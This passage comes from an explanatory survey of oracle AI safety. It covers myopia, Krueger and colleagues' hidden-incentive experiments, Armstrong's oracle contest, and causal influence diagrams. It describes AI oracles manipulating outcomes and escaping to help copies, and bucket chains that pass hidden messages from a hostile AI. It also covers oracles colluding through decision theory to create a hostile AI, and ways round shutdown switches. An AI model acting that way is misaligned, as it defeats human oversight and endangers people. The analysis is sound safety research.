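The proof for the counterfactual oracle also requires the oracle to be episodic. Ofer's example, in which failure scrambles a model and success preserves it, had shown that some training methods favour models that act for the sake of later episodes. Hubinger distinguished two ways this could happen. In population-based training, developers train many models side by side and regularly replace the worst with copies of the best. Models that set up their own later success tend to survive, so the method itself rewards looking ahead. Ordinary gradient descent gives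 no such reward, but he found it quite plausible that it would produce a far-sighted model anyway, because such models might be simpler or easier to find.

Dai doubted that this applied to gradient descent. A model that sacrifices accuracy today for an easier task next week has a higher loss today. Some of its parameters presumably control how far ahead it plans, and gradient descent would keep adjusting them until the model planned no further than the current episode.

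Hubinger answered with the example of reinforcement learning, where a model takes several steps within an episode and has to weigh later steps against earlier ones. If episodes aren't clearly separated in the real world, the model would naturally generalise by continuing to weigh the future beyond the point where the developers meant it to stop. Dai replied that an oracle trained on single forecasts has no later steps to weigh. This is a good reason to prefer single forecasts, though it is less reassuring for a developer who starts with a model that has already learned to plan on another task.

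A model can also act to benefit other episodes without caring about them. Trazzi suggested that an intelligent oracle would know that a nearly identical copy would face a similar question after the shutdown, and would try to escape to help it. Others replied that this depends on how the oracle reasons. An oracle that wants only its present reward has no reason to help a copy if it considers only what its own answer will cause, but it may have one if it treats its choice as settling what all its copies do. Trazzi agreed that an oracle of the first kind would have no reason to help, but did not see how shutting a system down would produce such an oracle.

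*Open Problems with Myopia* describes another route, which doesn't require the agent to care about its copies. Suppose that pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 but takes 10 from every agent after the 1,000th timestep. If an agent thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past that point, not pressing is in its own interest. An oracle that cannot tell one Saturday from another is in a similar position. A commenter on Dai's post gave a more alarming version, in which the oracle arranges for someone to run many copies of it that are certain to get a perfect score, so that it is probably one of them. The commenter accepted that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared there, which makes it another question of inner alignment.

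### Experiments on hidden incentives

The dispute so far had rested on argument. In 2019, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, pointed out that developers often assume a system's decisions do not affect the data it will see later. This assumption fails on a news site, for example, where the choice of articles changes what readers like. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, then tested which training methods lead a model to exploit such effects. They call an incentive for a behaviour hidden if the behaviour would improve the model's performance but the training method does not lead the model to learn it.

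Krueger and colleagues tested supervised learning with a model that repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both have an average of 0, so the best prediction is always 0 for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will not vary in the next round. This false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round and removes the other number's variance from the loss in the next. Models trained by gradient descent alone almost never made such predictions. Models trained with population-based training as well often did, especially in large populations with frequent replacement.

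The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move. Whatever the agent did before, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithm to count only the current reward, so the agent should defect. It learned to defect under a standard method that adjusts the agent directly towards higher reward, but population-based training again produced cooperation.

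The population method favored cooperators even when it replaced agents after every round based only on their latest reward, which rules out selection over a longer period as the explanation. Krueger and colleagues think the cause is a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a round ago, so its latest reward is likely to be 0, while habitual defectors get −0.5. The method therefore copies the cooperators, because their reward is higher.

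The same correlation can mislead a single agent. Q-learning is a common method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. With no weight on future rewards and no population of agents, it still ended up cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. Christiano had said that most methods in use converge, at least roughly, on maximising reward within each episode. This result is an exception. It is a rather special case, though, because the agent could not see its previous move, which affected its reward more than its current move did.

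Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. With N learners and N copies of the environment, learner i moves to copy (i + t) mod N at step t, so the next learner there gets the benefit of its investment. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in most of the tests, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and replacement after every step.

It did not work on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. The site's readers grow more interested in the topic of the top story, and those who dislike the story visit less often. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove the audience faster towards a single type of reader. Only models with an accuracy above about 60 per cent showed the effect, which suggests that weaker ones could not learn to produce it. The researchers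 built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so it cannot be used to measure how large those reactions are on a real site.

These results matter for erasure because erasure only stops the answer to the current question from influencing its own score. Forecasts that people read in earlier weeks can still change the bakery. If they drive away the less regular customers, sales become steadier and the oracle's erased forecasts score better. Gradient descent on one episode at a time does not reward this effect. A developer who ran 20 versions of the oracle in 20 towns and kept the one with the best scores after a year would reward it, even if every score came from a perfect erasure. If all 20 versions served the same town, they would share the benefit equally, which is the idea behind context swapping.

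Newer work studies the same incentive within a single task. On AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, David Lindner described an experiment in which an AI first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. The developer can judge the program only by these tests, so an AI rewarded at the end gains by writing tests that almost any program would pass. Lindner's method, called MONA, rewards each step separately, based on an overseer's judgement of whether it will be useful later. The AI then gains nothing from easy tests unless the overseer approves of them, so the method depends on an overseer who can recognise a bad test.

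One of the researchers behind the prisoner's dilemma test has since proposed giving it to language models by training them further on the game, with rewards for the current round only. The results would be hard to interpret, because a model might cooperate because it is imitating a far-sighted character from its training text, or defect because it has read about the test and recognises it.

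## Useful questions for oracles, and what goes wrong when several run

Most of the oracles so far have forecast a number or picked an item from a list. Armstrong wanted to know how much more people could get from the two designs without adding to the danger. In July 2019 he offered $1,000 in prizes through *Contest*, with $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for promising ideas that didn't quite work. After the first entries arrived, he also required entrants to say how long each episode lasts and how to calculate the reward by the end of it.

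Many entries broke this rule. One person wanted to ask "What is good?" and was told that anyone who scores the answer must already have a definition of good. The winning questions are mostly ingenious ways of producing a score. Armstrong named the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*

### Predicting work that people would have done anyway

Wei Dai won the prize for the counterfactual oracle. In one of his entries, researchers ask the oracle to predict the best posts that will appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety work, during some future period. Usually they read the predicted posts at once. After an erasure, they see nothing and keep writing and voting as they would have without an oracle. When the period ends, a program uses a machine-learning model to measure how closely the predictions resemble the posts with the most votes.

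If the period is a year and the predictions are good, the researchers usually get a year's work in an afternoon. Dai thought this was safe because the posts would be similar to what the researchers would have written themselves. The weak point is the model that measures similarity, because an oracle might find a text that the model wrongly rates as a perfect match. Dai suggested using a simpler measure if the model was not secure.

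He extended the idea to newspapers and journals, which could warn of disasters, and to crime records. In each case the oracle has a blind spot, because it is never scored on predicting an event that destroys its scoring system. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that someone attacks the system, and nine in ten attacks succeed. The oracle learns only from cases in which the system survives. Of every 100 cases, 70 have no attack and 3 have a failed attack, so it puts the chance of an attack at 3 in 73, or about 4 per cent. Dai concluded that people could treat a forecast of a failed attack as a warning, provided they remembered that the real attack might well succeed.

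People can also repeat a question after reading the answer. In an entry called "Debate prep", a campaign asks for the transcript of a future debate, uses it to prepare the candidate, and repeats this until the transcripts consistently show the candidate winning. If an erasure happens, the candidate must debate with only the preparation done so far. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure in each round, the chance of at least one erasure over 20 rounds is about 18 per cent.

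In another entry, the oracle answers what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine then does it. After an erasure, the committee has to meet and decide. The committee could recommend asking the oracle further questions, to compare the consequences of many actions before choosing one. This is no longer an oracle in the usual sense, because no person reads the answer before the machine acts on it.

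### Scores that need little or no human work

Some entrants found questions whose answers a program can score without human help. One entrant described 100 mice with cancer whose treatments and deaths researchers had recorded years earlier. The oracle must write a program that predicts how long each mouse lived from a description of its illness and treatment. After an erasure, an automatic checker runs the program on the 100 cases. The score also rewards short programs, which stops the oracle from submitting a copy of itself.

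A stranger proposal was for questions with an n-bit answer that people can check but dare not ask for directly. After an erasure, a machine generates n random bits and people check whether they are a correct answer. The oracle gets a reward of 1 if they are correct and match what it wrote. It also gets 1 if the random bits form a message that gets it released, which happens with probability p. In an erasure, its expected reward is therefore 2⁻ⁿ + p for writing a correct answer and p for writing anything else. A correct answer always has the higher expected reward, but the advantage is only about one in a million for a 20-bit answer and far too small to matter for a page of text. The entrant also recognized that a wrong text might persuade people to mark it as correct.

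A similar method turns a low-bandwidth question into a counterfactual one. After an erasure, people pick an option at random from the list, carry it out and score the result. The oracle gets that score only if it had named the same option. (The entrant set the reward for a mismatch at minus infinity, which would make every answer equally bad on average. Zero works if no score is negative.) People rarely have to score anything, so they could ask a long series of oracles for advice on a task such as designing a processor, and stop at the first erasure. The drawback is a very weak signal. With 1,000 options and one erasure in every 100 episodes, only one episode in 100,000 has a matching answer to score.

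Another entry addresses the complaint that a counterfactual oracle describes a world without its answer. The oracle chooses a message and a delivery time, and the machine delivers the message at that time unless there is an erasure. If there is, people finish the episode, then enter the message they wish they had received and when they wish it had arrived. If the oracle chose the same message, it is scored on how close its time was to theirs. A research group could use this as an alarm that sounds when its project is about to become dangerous or stop being worthwhile. Nobody learns of an erasure until the end of the episode, so everything up to the alarm happens as the oracle predicted, and the group keeps the results it already has.

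### The two winners for the short list

Dai shared the low-bandwidth prize for a question about crime. The oracle is asked where to find evidence of the most serious crime now in progress or being planned, and it gives a position on Earth and a kind of place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search there. If they find enough evidence, they do a more thorough search of the people it implicates, and the reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. This design has no erasure, so people must carry out a search and judge the result every time.

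The evidence already exists when the oracle answers, so naming the place does not create it. But the list of possible places is long. An answer takes about 46 bits if the Earth's surface is divided into squares 10 metres across, with 16 kinds of place, and about 27 bits even for a city of 1,000 square kilometres. The question also lets an oracle influence whom the police investigate, and Dai himself described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state". Another entry applied the method to software, with a list of code locations and types of bug. An answer takes just under 20 bits for 100,000 lines and eight types, and a commenter noted that existing tools for locating faults could reduce this.

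The other winner, a user called William_S, wanted help criticising plans for building a safe AI. People list lines of thought about what might be wrong with a plan. The oracle picks one, and people compare it with another chosen at random, as the funder did with research projects. They spend the same time thinking through each and reward the oracle if its choice was more useful. A line of thought that exposes a fatal mistake counts as very useful. People do all the thinking, and the oracle contributes 6 bits if the list has 64 lines.

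This question suits the design better than the other one, because the list really is short and the oracle adds no words of its own. But the answers are hard to judge. An entrant who proposed something very similar admitted that it rewards apparent rather than actual insight. An oracle could score well by picking a criticism that sounds devastating and leads people to drop a good plan.

### Using an oracle to help answer its own questions

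Hubinger won $50 for applying the counterfactual oracle to Christiano's iterated amplification scheme. In that scheme, a person answers a hard question with the help of an AI that handles easier parts of it. Developers train the AI to imitate the answers the two produce together, and the person then uses the improved AI to answer harder questions.

Suppose the baker asks whether to open a second shop. The oracle M writes an answer M(Q) to her question Q. After an erasure, a person H has to answer Q without seeing M(Q), but may ask the oracle any other question, such as what the rent would be or how many people walk past. Write H(Q | M) for that person's answer and d for a program that measures how far apart two answers are. The oracle's loss is

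L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

The smaller questions have erasures of their own, which people handle in the same way.

Dai noted that the person usually reads the oracle's answers to the smaller questions, so the oracle might choose answers that make the person's final answer easy to predict instead of answers that help. This problem is related to the one that led Armstrong to forbid asking again. Another participant described an extreme case in which the oracle could answer every question with an argument so convincing that the reader repeats it as his own answer. The two answers would then match perfectly on every question except the simplest ones, which people answer without help.

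Christiano replied that the oracle tries to do well only on the question it is answering, so it has no reason to make another one easier. If it did care about its other answers, it would also want to make next week's question easier, and the design would fail even without smaller questions. Dai thought the two cases still differed, because an answer given today can affect which question somebody asks next week, while an answer to a smaller question can improve the oracle's score on a main question that is already fixed.

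Hubinger tried to repair the scheme by rewarding the oracle only when the machine erases every answer involved. If a question is split into three smaller ones and each answer has an independent one in a hundred chance of being erased, all four are erased once in 100 million episodes. Dai added that people would then have to do all the work themselves. If each question splits into three for ten levels, there are 59,049 questions at the bottom.

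Hubinger then proposed subtracting from each loss the average loss on the other erased questions, so that the losses always add up to zero and the oracle's copies cannot all gain by cooperating. He also pointed out that the subtraction does not change the result of gradient descent, because the subtracted number comes from a separate copy of the model and stays fixed when training adjusts the model. The repair works only if the developer can directly set the model's goals.

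Christiano's broader criticism was that working out which behaviour would earn the most reward is a poor guide to which model a training method would find. Dai remarked that the contest had asked for that kind of reasoning. Christiano also doubted that erasures were needed, since ordinary training on recorded outcomes gives a model no credit for changing them. He accepted that such training settles on a self-confirming answer, but asked why this would be bad. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, it would be bad for the bank if the answer settled at 90 per cent.

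### Messages from a hostile future

Someone had asked Dai what would happen if another AI would have written some of the predicted forum posts to manipulate their readers. Dai suggested predicting a private forum instead. A user called cousin_it realised that the problem was much more general, and Armstrong gave him $150, the largest of the smaller prizes.

cousin_it had entered a question of his own. People promise that if the oracle's answer is erased, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. If a hostile AI would take over during that week, however, it would write the message instead of them. The oracle would then predict the hostile AI's words correctly, and people would read them a week before the AI existed. A chain of such oracles, each passing on a message from the next, could carry its words back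 much further. cousin_it called this a bucket brigade, and Armstrong later called it a bucket chain.

Armstrong worked out a version in which the oracle only forecasts a number. Suppose a baker asks an oracle at noon on 10 June how many loaves she will have sold by noon on 12 June. A hostile AI is going to start up at 6 p.m. on 11 June, whatever the oracle answers. If the machine erases the answer, which happens in one case out of 100, this AI has 18 hours to take control of the till or the scoring program. It can then read the stored answer and give the oracle a perfect score only if the last digits of the forecast contain a message that would have led a reader to start a hostile AI on the evening of 10 June. An oracle that foresees this has a reason to include the message. In the other 99 cases, people read the message and the AI starts up a day early.

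Now suppose another oracle had answered a question at noon on 9 June, to be scored at noon on 11 June. By itself it would have been safe, because the hostile AI was due to start six hours after the scoring. But the later oracle's answer has brought that start forward to 10 June, which is within the earlier oracle's prediction horizon.

| Oracle answers at noon on | Scored at noon on | Hostile AI that can reward it starts on the evening of | Its answer moves the start to the evening of |
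|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 12 June | 11 June | 10 June |
| 9 June | 11 June | 10 June | 9 June |
| 8 June | 10 June | 9 June | 8 June |

The horizons do not have to be equal. They only have to overlap, with enough time in each for the AI to gain control.

The oracles in this chain can reason in the ordinary way. A stored answer causes a hostile AI to hand out a reward, which breaks the assumption that an erased answer has no effect on the oracle's own score. The hostile AI has to reason in a more unusual way, because it rewards the oracle in a world where nobody read the message but benefits only in the world where people did.

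Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes this kind of choice. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

After the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. An agent using causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects, so it keeps the money. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have looked best before the toss, so it pays, as LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* explains.

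The hostile AI has much better odds than Omega's victim, because it loses in one case out of a hundred and gains in the other 99. If it loses 1 unit by rewarding the oracle, the policy is worthwhile whenever an earlier start is worth more than about 0.01 units. This only works if the AI cares about worlds other than its own, and nobody knows how likely that is. Armstrong also worried about a future with several possible AIs, some friendly and some hostile, in which only the hostile ones would make such deals.

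### Breaking the chain

cousin_it concluded that nobody should use oracles that can write long answers. Dai found this too categorical, since such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances. Several proposals would at least make the chain shorter.

One fix is joint erasure, which rewards the oracle of 9 June only if the machine erases its answer and every other answer that people would read before it is scored. The oracle then predicts a world in which nobody reads the forecast of 10 June, so the hostile AI arrives too late to reward it. Joint erasure requires a complete list of the other oracles. A less demanding rule gives some of the same protection. Whenever an oracle with an N-day horizon has an erasure, everybody stops using oracles for N days, and insurance compensates those who lose their forecasts. An erasure on 9 June would then prevent anyone from asking a question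 on 10 June. Neither rule protects the oracle of 10 June, because the AI that would reward it would arrive anyway.

Short horizons help with that case too. If an oracle forecasts only a few minutes ahead, a hostile AI has to appear, take over and deliver the reward within those minutes. Armstrong took this as a reason to let oracles write longer answers when their horizons are shorter.

People could also agree on a moment that no horizon may cross. If they chose noon on 10 June, nobody could use the oracle of 9 June, and the chain could not reach any earlier one. The oracle of 10 June could still bring the AI forward by a day. The agreement would have to cover every oracle that might form a link in the chain. cousin_it expected people to be tempted to break it, because longer and overlapping horizons are more useful.

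Armstrong's last proposal uses a threat of shutdown. Suppose an oracle makes a forecast every day for the next year and discounts future rewards by 10 per cent a day. If it earns 0.9 a day for honest forecasts, the year's rewards are worth about 9 at the start. A hostile AI that takes over on day 60 can offer at most 1 a day from then on, which is worth 0.018 at the start. People confirm the rewards only at the end of the year. If a takeover seems imminent, they shut the oracle down and cancel all its rewards. A 1 per cent risk of shutdown therefore lowers the oracle's expected reward by 0.09, five times the most the AI can offer.

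This works only if people notice the takeover in time and the hostile AI cannot disable the switch. Armstrong thought a switch might be easier to protect here than in the usual case, because the AI must seize it from outside a box that people designed.

A commenter preferred to limit what people read. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a hostile AI will appear within a month and control the message the oracle is predicting. If people read one predicted message, they run a 1 per cent risk of reading the AI's words. If they ask only whether the chance of a "yes" to some research question is above 20 per cent, the possibility of a hostile AI can shift that chance by at most one percentage point, so it can change the reply only when the chance would otherwise be very close to 20 per cent.

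### When other people's oracles are not erased

Several oracles can spoil one another's forecasts even if no AI is hostile. An erasure hides one oracle's answer, but people may still be reading the others' answers. A commenter gave the example of several groups that each build an oracle to predict the stock market. If their erasures are independent, each oracle learns from days when the market reacted to the other oracles' predictions.

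Take the company in Armstrong's toy market that would have made 6 without a forecast and makes 4.2 + 0.6x once readers have seen a forecast of x. Suppose two newspapers each publish a counterfactual oracle's forecast, and readers act on the average of the forecasts they see. Each oracle has one erasure in a hundred. When the machine erases one forecast, readers still see the other 99 times out of 100. If both oracles announce x, the average profit after an erasure is

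0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6

Setting this equal to x gives a forecast of about 10.39. With no protection, the self-confirming forecast is 10.5, so a single rival removes almost all the benefit of erasure. With ten newspapers, the chance that the nine other forecasts are all erased is one in 10¹⁸.

If the newspapers cooperate, they can easily fix this by sharing one random draw that erases both forecasts at once. Each oracle then learns to answer 6. If they keep separate draws and score only the episodes in which both forecasts are erased, they get one score in 10,000 episodes instead of one in 100. The newspapers' problem is more pressing than the bucket chain because it can arise with ordinary programs that average past results, as long as their owners don't coordinate.

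### Two oracles that make a deal

Armstrong first thought that the bucket chain could only speed up the arrival of a hostile AI that was already coming. He then realized that two oracles could create one. Each could put into its answer the design of a hostile AI that would reward the other oracle. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it loses almost no reward by causing a disaster when people do read it.

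In his model, Oracle 1 can give an honest answer x1 or a harmful answer y1, and Oracle 2 can give x2 or y2. Suppose each oracle's answer has an independent 1% chance of being erased. With no hostile AI, an erased honest answer earns a reward of 0.8. An erased harmful answer earns 0.7 because hiding the design in it makes the forecast slightly less accurate. If people read y2 while Oracle 1's answer is erased, the resulting hostile AI gives Oracle 1 a reward of 1 for y1 and 0 for x1. The same holds with the oracles swapped. If people read both answers, neither oracle gets a reward.

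Oracle 1's expected reward, given that its own answer is erased, is then

| | Oracle 2 gives x2 | Oracle 2 gives y2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle 1 gives x1 | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Oracle 1 gives y1 | 0.7 | 0.997 |

For example, the 0.997 combines a 99 per cent chance that people read y2, which earns 1, with a 1 per cent chance that both answers are erased, which earns 0.7. Both oracles do better if both are harmful than if both are honest.

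The oracles' behavior depends on which decision theory they use. An oracle using causal decision theory considers only the effects of its own answer. An agent using functional decision theory chooses the output of its decision procedure that has the best effects across every copy of that procedure (MIRI, *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, 2017). Two agents who know that they both follow this theory cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because they are running the same procedure. In the same way, two oracles using functional decision theory would both choose the harmful answer.

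Making our own oracle causal does not solve the problem if someone else's is functional. Suppose Oracle 1 is causal, Oracle 2 is functional, and each can read the other's code. Oracle 2 commits to y2 because it correctly predicts that Oracle 1 will see the commitment, compare 0.997 with 0.008, and choose y1. A causal Oracle 2 would have no reason to commit, because it would treat Oracle 1's prediction about it as a fact it could not change.

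Armstrong considers a group of purely causal counterfactual oracles safe because they cannot make a deal with each other. The table shows that their safety also depends on what they expect from each other. If two oracles each happened to expect a harmful answer from the other, neither would gain by being honest.

An oracle may try to cooperate with other oracles without knowing whether any exist. A commenter pointed out that an oracle asked about tomorrow's weather might suspect that there are others like it. It could then write a message that persuades people to reward every oracle that wrote such a message, hoping that the others have done the same. Building only one oracle therefore protects against this only if that oracle is sure there are no others.

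### An oracle that refuses every deal

Armstrong's answer was an oracle he called the anti-FDT agent, after the initials of functional decision theory. It begins with a harmless default answer d, such as a blank page. It assumes that its decision procedure produces d, and works out what everyone else would do in that case, including any copies of itself and anyone who predicts it. It then treats their behaviour as fixed and picks the answer with the best effects. In symbols, it chooses

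argmax over o of 𝔼(R | its procedure produces d, its own answer is o)

Suppose Oracle 1 works like this and Oracle 2 is functional. If Oracle 1's answer were a blank page, nobody who read it would build an AI to reward Oracle 2. Oracle 2 would then earn 0.8 for x2 and 0.7 for y2, so Oracle 1 concludes that Oracle 2 will give x2. If Oracle 2 gives x2, Oracle 1 earns 0.8 for the honest answer x1 and 0.7 for y1, so it answers honestly.

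A commenter had a similar idea for oracles that predict by simulating a world without themselves. Such an oracle would also search its simulation for any process with the same logical structure as itself and delete that process's output. Otherwise, an oracle forecasting share prices and another forecasting harvests might each find the same hostile program in the other's figures and reproduce it. That outcome is consistent, but the example does not explain why the oracles would reach it rather than a pair of harmless forecasts.

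Oracle 2 can try to get round the refusal by pretending that it would give y2 whatever happened. If Oracle 1 believes this, it takes y2 as fixed and answers y1. Armstrong compares the tactic to a kidnapper insisting that he will kill the hostages. Oracle 1 must notice that Oracle 2 has no interest in y2 for its own sake. It must also notice if an earlier agent built Oracle 2 to give y2 for this purpose, and then work out what that agent would have done. Oracle 1 does not have to distinguish a fair trade from extortion, since it ignores both, but this is the only simplification.

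The anti-FDT agent also acts on a false assumption about the other player. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose an anti-FDT agent wants a match and its default is heads. It assumes that its opponent will respond to heads by showing tails, so it shows tails. An opponent who can follow this reasoning shows heads and wins every time.

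The choice of default also affects safety. Two anti-FDT agents playing the game in the table would each assume that the other gives the default, and so would give it too. If the default were the harmful answer, both would give it.

Armstrong recommended the design only for oracles. It defects against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma, and it would have an incentive to replace itself with a successor that reasons differently. Developers would have to keep both the oracle and its training from removing its original way of reasoning.

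The safety of oracles doesn't depend on whether functional decision theory is correct, since an oracle that reasons badly can still make a deal. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises the theory using a puzzle with two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million only if a reliable predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational because it always yields $1,000 more, even though most people who do so leave with only $1,000.

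A more serious objection is that an oracle may not know which oracle it is. Even a causal reasoner may then ask which policy would be best for all the oracles it might be, and so behave like a functional reasoner. Armstrong proposed telling the oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question. Ofer objected that a distant superintelligence could be simulating the oracle, instructions included, and rewarding it for whatever answer the superintelligence wants. Armstrong replied that the oracle could give such worlds a probability of zero, which would deal with all but the most powerful simulators. Ofer answered that this assumption would have to be built in before the oracle exists. A developer who trains a large model on general questions cannot add it later in the question. Ofer's objection seems right for trained systems, since ordinary training does not set such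 a probability to exactly zero.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a later proposal for agents that do not look beyond their present task, began with puzzles like the one about the boxes. It then switched to simple models of training and of incentives to deceive, because the puzzles did not make clear how much ability an agent would lose by becoming less deceptive.

### Short answers given in turn

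Low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn can cooperate even if all of them reason causally. As with the flour merchant's two 5-bit oracles, Oracle 1 can write half of a message that leads people to build a hostile AI, knowing that Oracle 2 will gain by finishing it. Because Oracle 1's answer causes Oracle 2's, causal reasoning leads Oracle 1 to make the harmful choice, and using the anti-FDT agent doesn't prevent this.

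Counterfactual oracles resist this version of the plan because the AI appears only when people read both answers, and neither oracle gets a reward when that happens.

If the low-bandwidth oracles instead answer at the same time and in isolation, Oracle 1's answer can no longer influence Oracle 2's. Armstrong reaches the following verdicts on groups of oracles with overlapping episodes.

| Oracles | All causal | Some or all functional, the rest causal | All anti-FDT |
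|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Safe | Dangerous | Safe |
| Low-bandwidth, answering together in isolation | Safe | Dangerous | Safe |
| Low-bandwidth, answering in turn | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |

He also thought one functional oracle would be harmless if all the others were anti-FDT agents.

Running episodes one at a time protects both designs, as long as each oracle knows its place in the order. But an oracle with a one-year prediction horizon would then prevent anyone else from using an oracle for a year.

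## Causal diagrams and scoring rules as tests of the incentive

An oracle gains by manipulating people only if its answer can change the outcome and the outcome can change its reward. In simple cases, a diagram is enough to check this. In 2019, researchers at the AI company DeepMind drew the counterfactual oracle as a causal influence diagram, which shows what a system decides, what it knows and how its decision leads to its reward. Other researchers have let people read every answer and looked for scoring rules that reward honesty.

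### Drawing the ordinary oracle

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a square, is a choice the system makes. A chance node, usually a circle, is anything else that can vary, such as the weather. A reward node, usually a diamond, is a quantity the system tries to maximise. An arrow from one node to another means the first influences the second. A dotted arrow into a decision node shows what the system knows when it chooses.

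For the baker's oracle, the main chain is

answer → what the baker does → Saturday's sales → reward

A dotted arrow also runs from the question to the answer. A solid arrow runs directly from the answer to the reward, because the score compares the answer with the sales.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a rule for finding incentives in such a diagram. A system has an "intervention incentive" on a node if it could get more reward by controlling that node as well as making its own decision. The first step is to delete every dotted arrow that carries no useful information. The diagram then permits an intervention incentive on a node exactly when the remaining arrows form a path from that node to the reward.

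Their example is an app that recommends how many calories to eat. It knows the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated only from that count. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so its dotted arrow is removed from the diagram, and the app would gain nothing from a different estimate. The direction of the arrows also matters. Dirty gym clothes are a sign that the user has exercised, but dirtying them some other way would not make the user fitter.

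In the baker's diagram, an arrow leads from sales to reward, so the oracle would benefit from controlling sales. That would be harmless if the oracle couldn't influence sales, but another path leads from its answer to them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) later named this combination an "instrumental control incentive", which a system has on a variable if it can influence its reward through that variable.

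### The twin diagram

A counterfactual oracle needs two causal diagrams, one for each result of the random draw. When people read the answer, the oracle's reward is always 0, so no arrow leads to the reward. When the machine erases the answer, an arrow leads from sales to the reward, but none leads from the answer to the baker. The oracle can therefore influence sales only when they don't affect its reward.

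A single diagram with the random draw as an extra chance node would be misleading. It would need an arrow from the answer to the baker, because she sometimes reads it, and one from sales to reward, because the sales sometimes count. Under the rule, there would then be a complete path from answer to sales to reward, although no episode ever uses all of it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these diagrams are poorly suited to cases where one event determines which arrows exist.

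A twin diagram avoids the problem by showing two worlds side by side. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, use one for the counterfactual oracle. For the baker it would contain these chains:

answer → what the baker does → Saturday's sales

blank screen → what the baker would do → sales without a forecast → reward

The weather and the customers' tastes feed into both chains, since the two worlds are the same until the screen lights up. The answer still has an arrow to the reward but no route to the sales that determine its score, so it affects the reward only through its accuracy. The real sales have no route to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing them.

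Ordinary supervised learning has a similar diagram, with no arrow from the answer to the label. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks* treats this as another way of breaking the route, arguing that a system trained this way keeps acting as if its answers cannot affect the outcome, even after people start to read them. That is an assumption about how training generalises, and the missing arrow in the training diagram cannot prove it.

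### When the diagram is wrong

Under this rule, the system has no incentive to control a node if no route leads from that node to the reward, whatever the probabilities are. A route means that some set of probabilities would create an incentive, but the actual ones might not. For example, the diagram is the same for a baker who ignores every forecast and one who follows them all, unless somebody knows enough to remove an arrow. The rule also cannot measure an incentive, so it does not distinguish an oracle that could slightly increase bread sales from one that could ruin a bank.

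The larger danger is that the diagram omits an arrow. Everitt and colleagues mention the game *Super Mario World*, in which a player can make the console run any code by performing a certain sequence of moves. A designer drawing a diagram of the game would be very unlikely to think of an arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score. The ways erasure can fail are also missing arrows. An arrow runs from the erased answer to a person if a technician reads the log file, and from the answer to the record of sales if the oracle can tamper with the till.

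A causal diagram that describes the world correctly may still not match the oracle's beliefs, and an oracle that wrongly believes that a causal link exists will act on that belief. The method also assumes a perfectly rational system that considers only what its decision causes. It therefore doesn't cover oracles that cooperate by treating their choice as settling what all their copies do, because no causal arrow represents the connection between their answers.

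Everitt and colleagues point out that the analysis is quick enough to repeat for several possible diagrams when nobody is sure which is right. This helps when people disagree about a particular arrow, but it can't account for an arrow that nobody has thought of.

### Erasure inside the oracle's model

With real erasures, the baker never sees some of her forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposed a counterfactual oracle that never withholds an answer, because the erasure happens only in the model the oracle uses for planning.

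In this design, a learning system observes the world and builds a model of how people and events respond to whatever appears on the screen. A planner then works with an edited copy of this model in which people always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle writes. The planner looks for the answer that would score best in that imaginary world, and the machine shows it to the real baker. The answer has no effect on sales in the edited model, so the planner has nothing to gain from manipulation.

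The learning system has to predict how people react to a blank screen, which is difficult when they have never seen one. Suppose, as in the toy market, that a company makes 70 per cent of its baseline profit plus 60 per cent of the published forecast. If the oracle has published 10.5 every year and the company has made 10.5 every year, the record fits equally well a company with a baseline of 6 that responds to forecasts and one with a baseline of 10.5 that ignores them. One real erasure would show which it is, because the profit that year would be close to either 6 or 10.5.

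More varied forecasts are of limited help. Forecasts of 6 and 8 would lead to profits of 7.8 and 9, and a straight line through these points gives 4.2 for a forecast of zero. But a blank screen is not a forecast of zero, and the company would make 6 with a blank screen.

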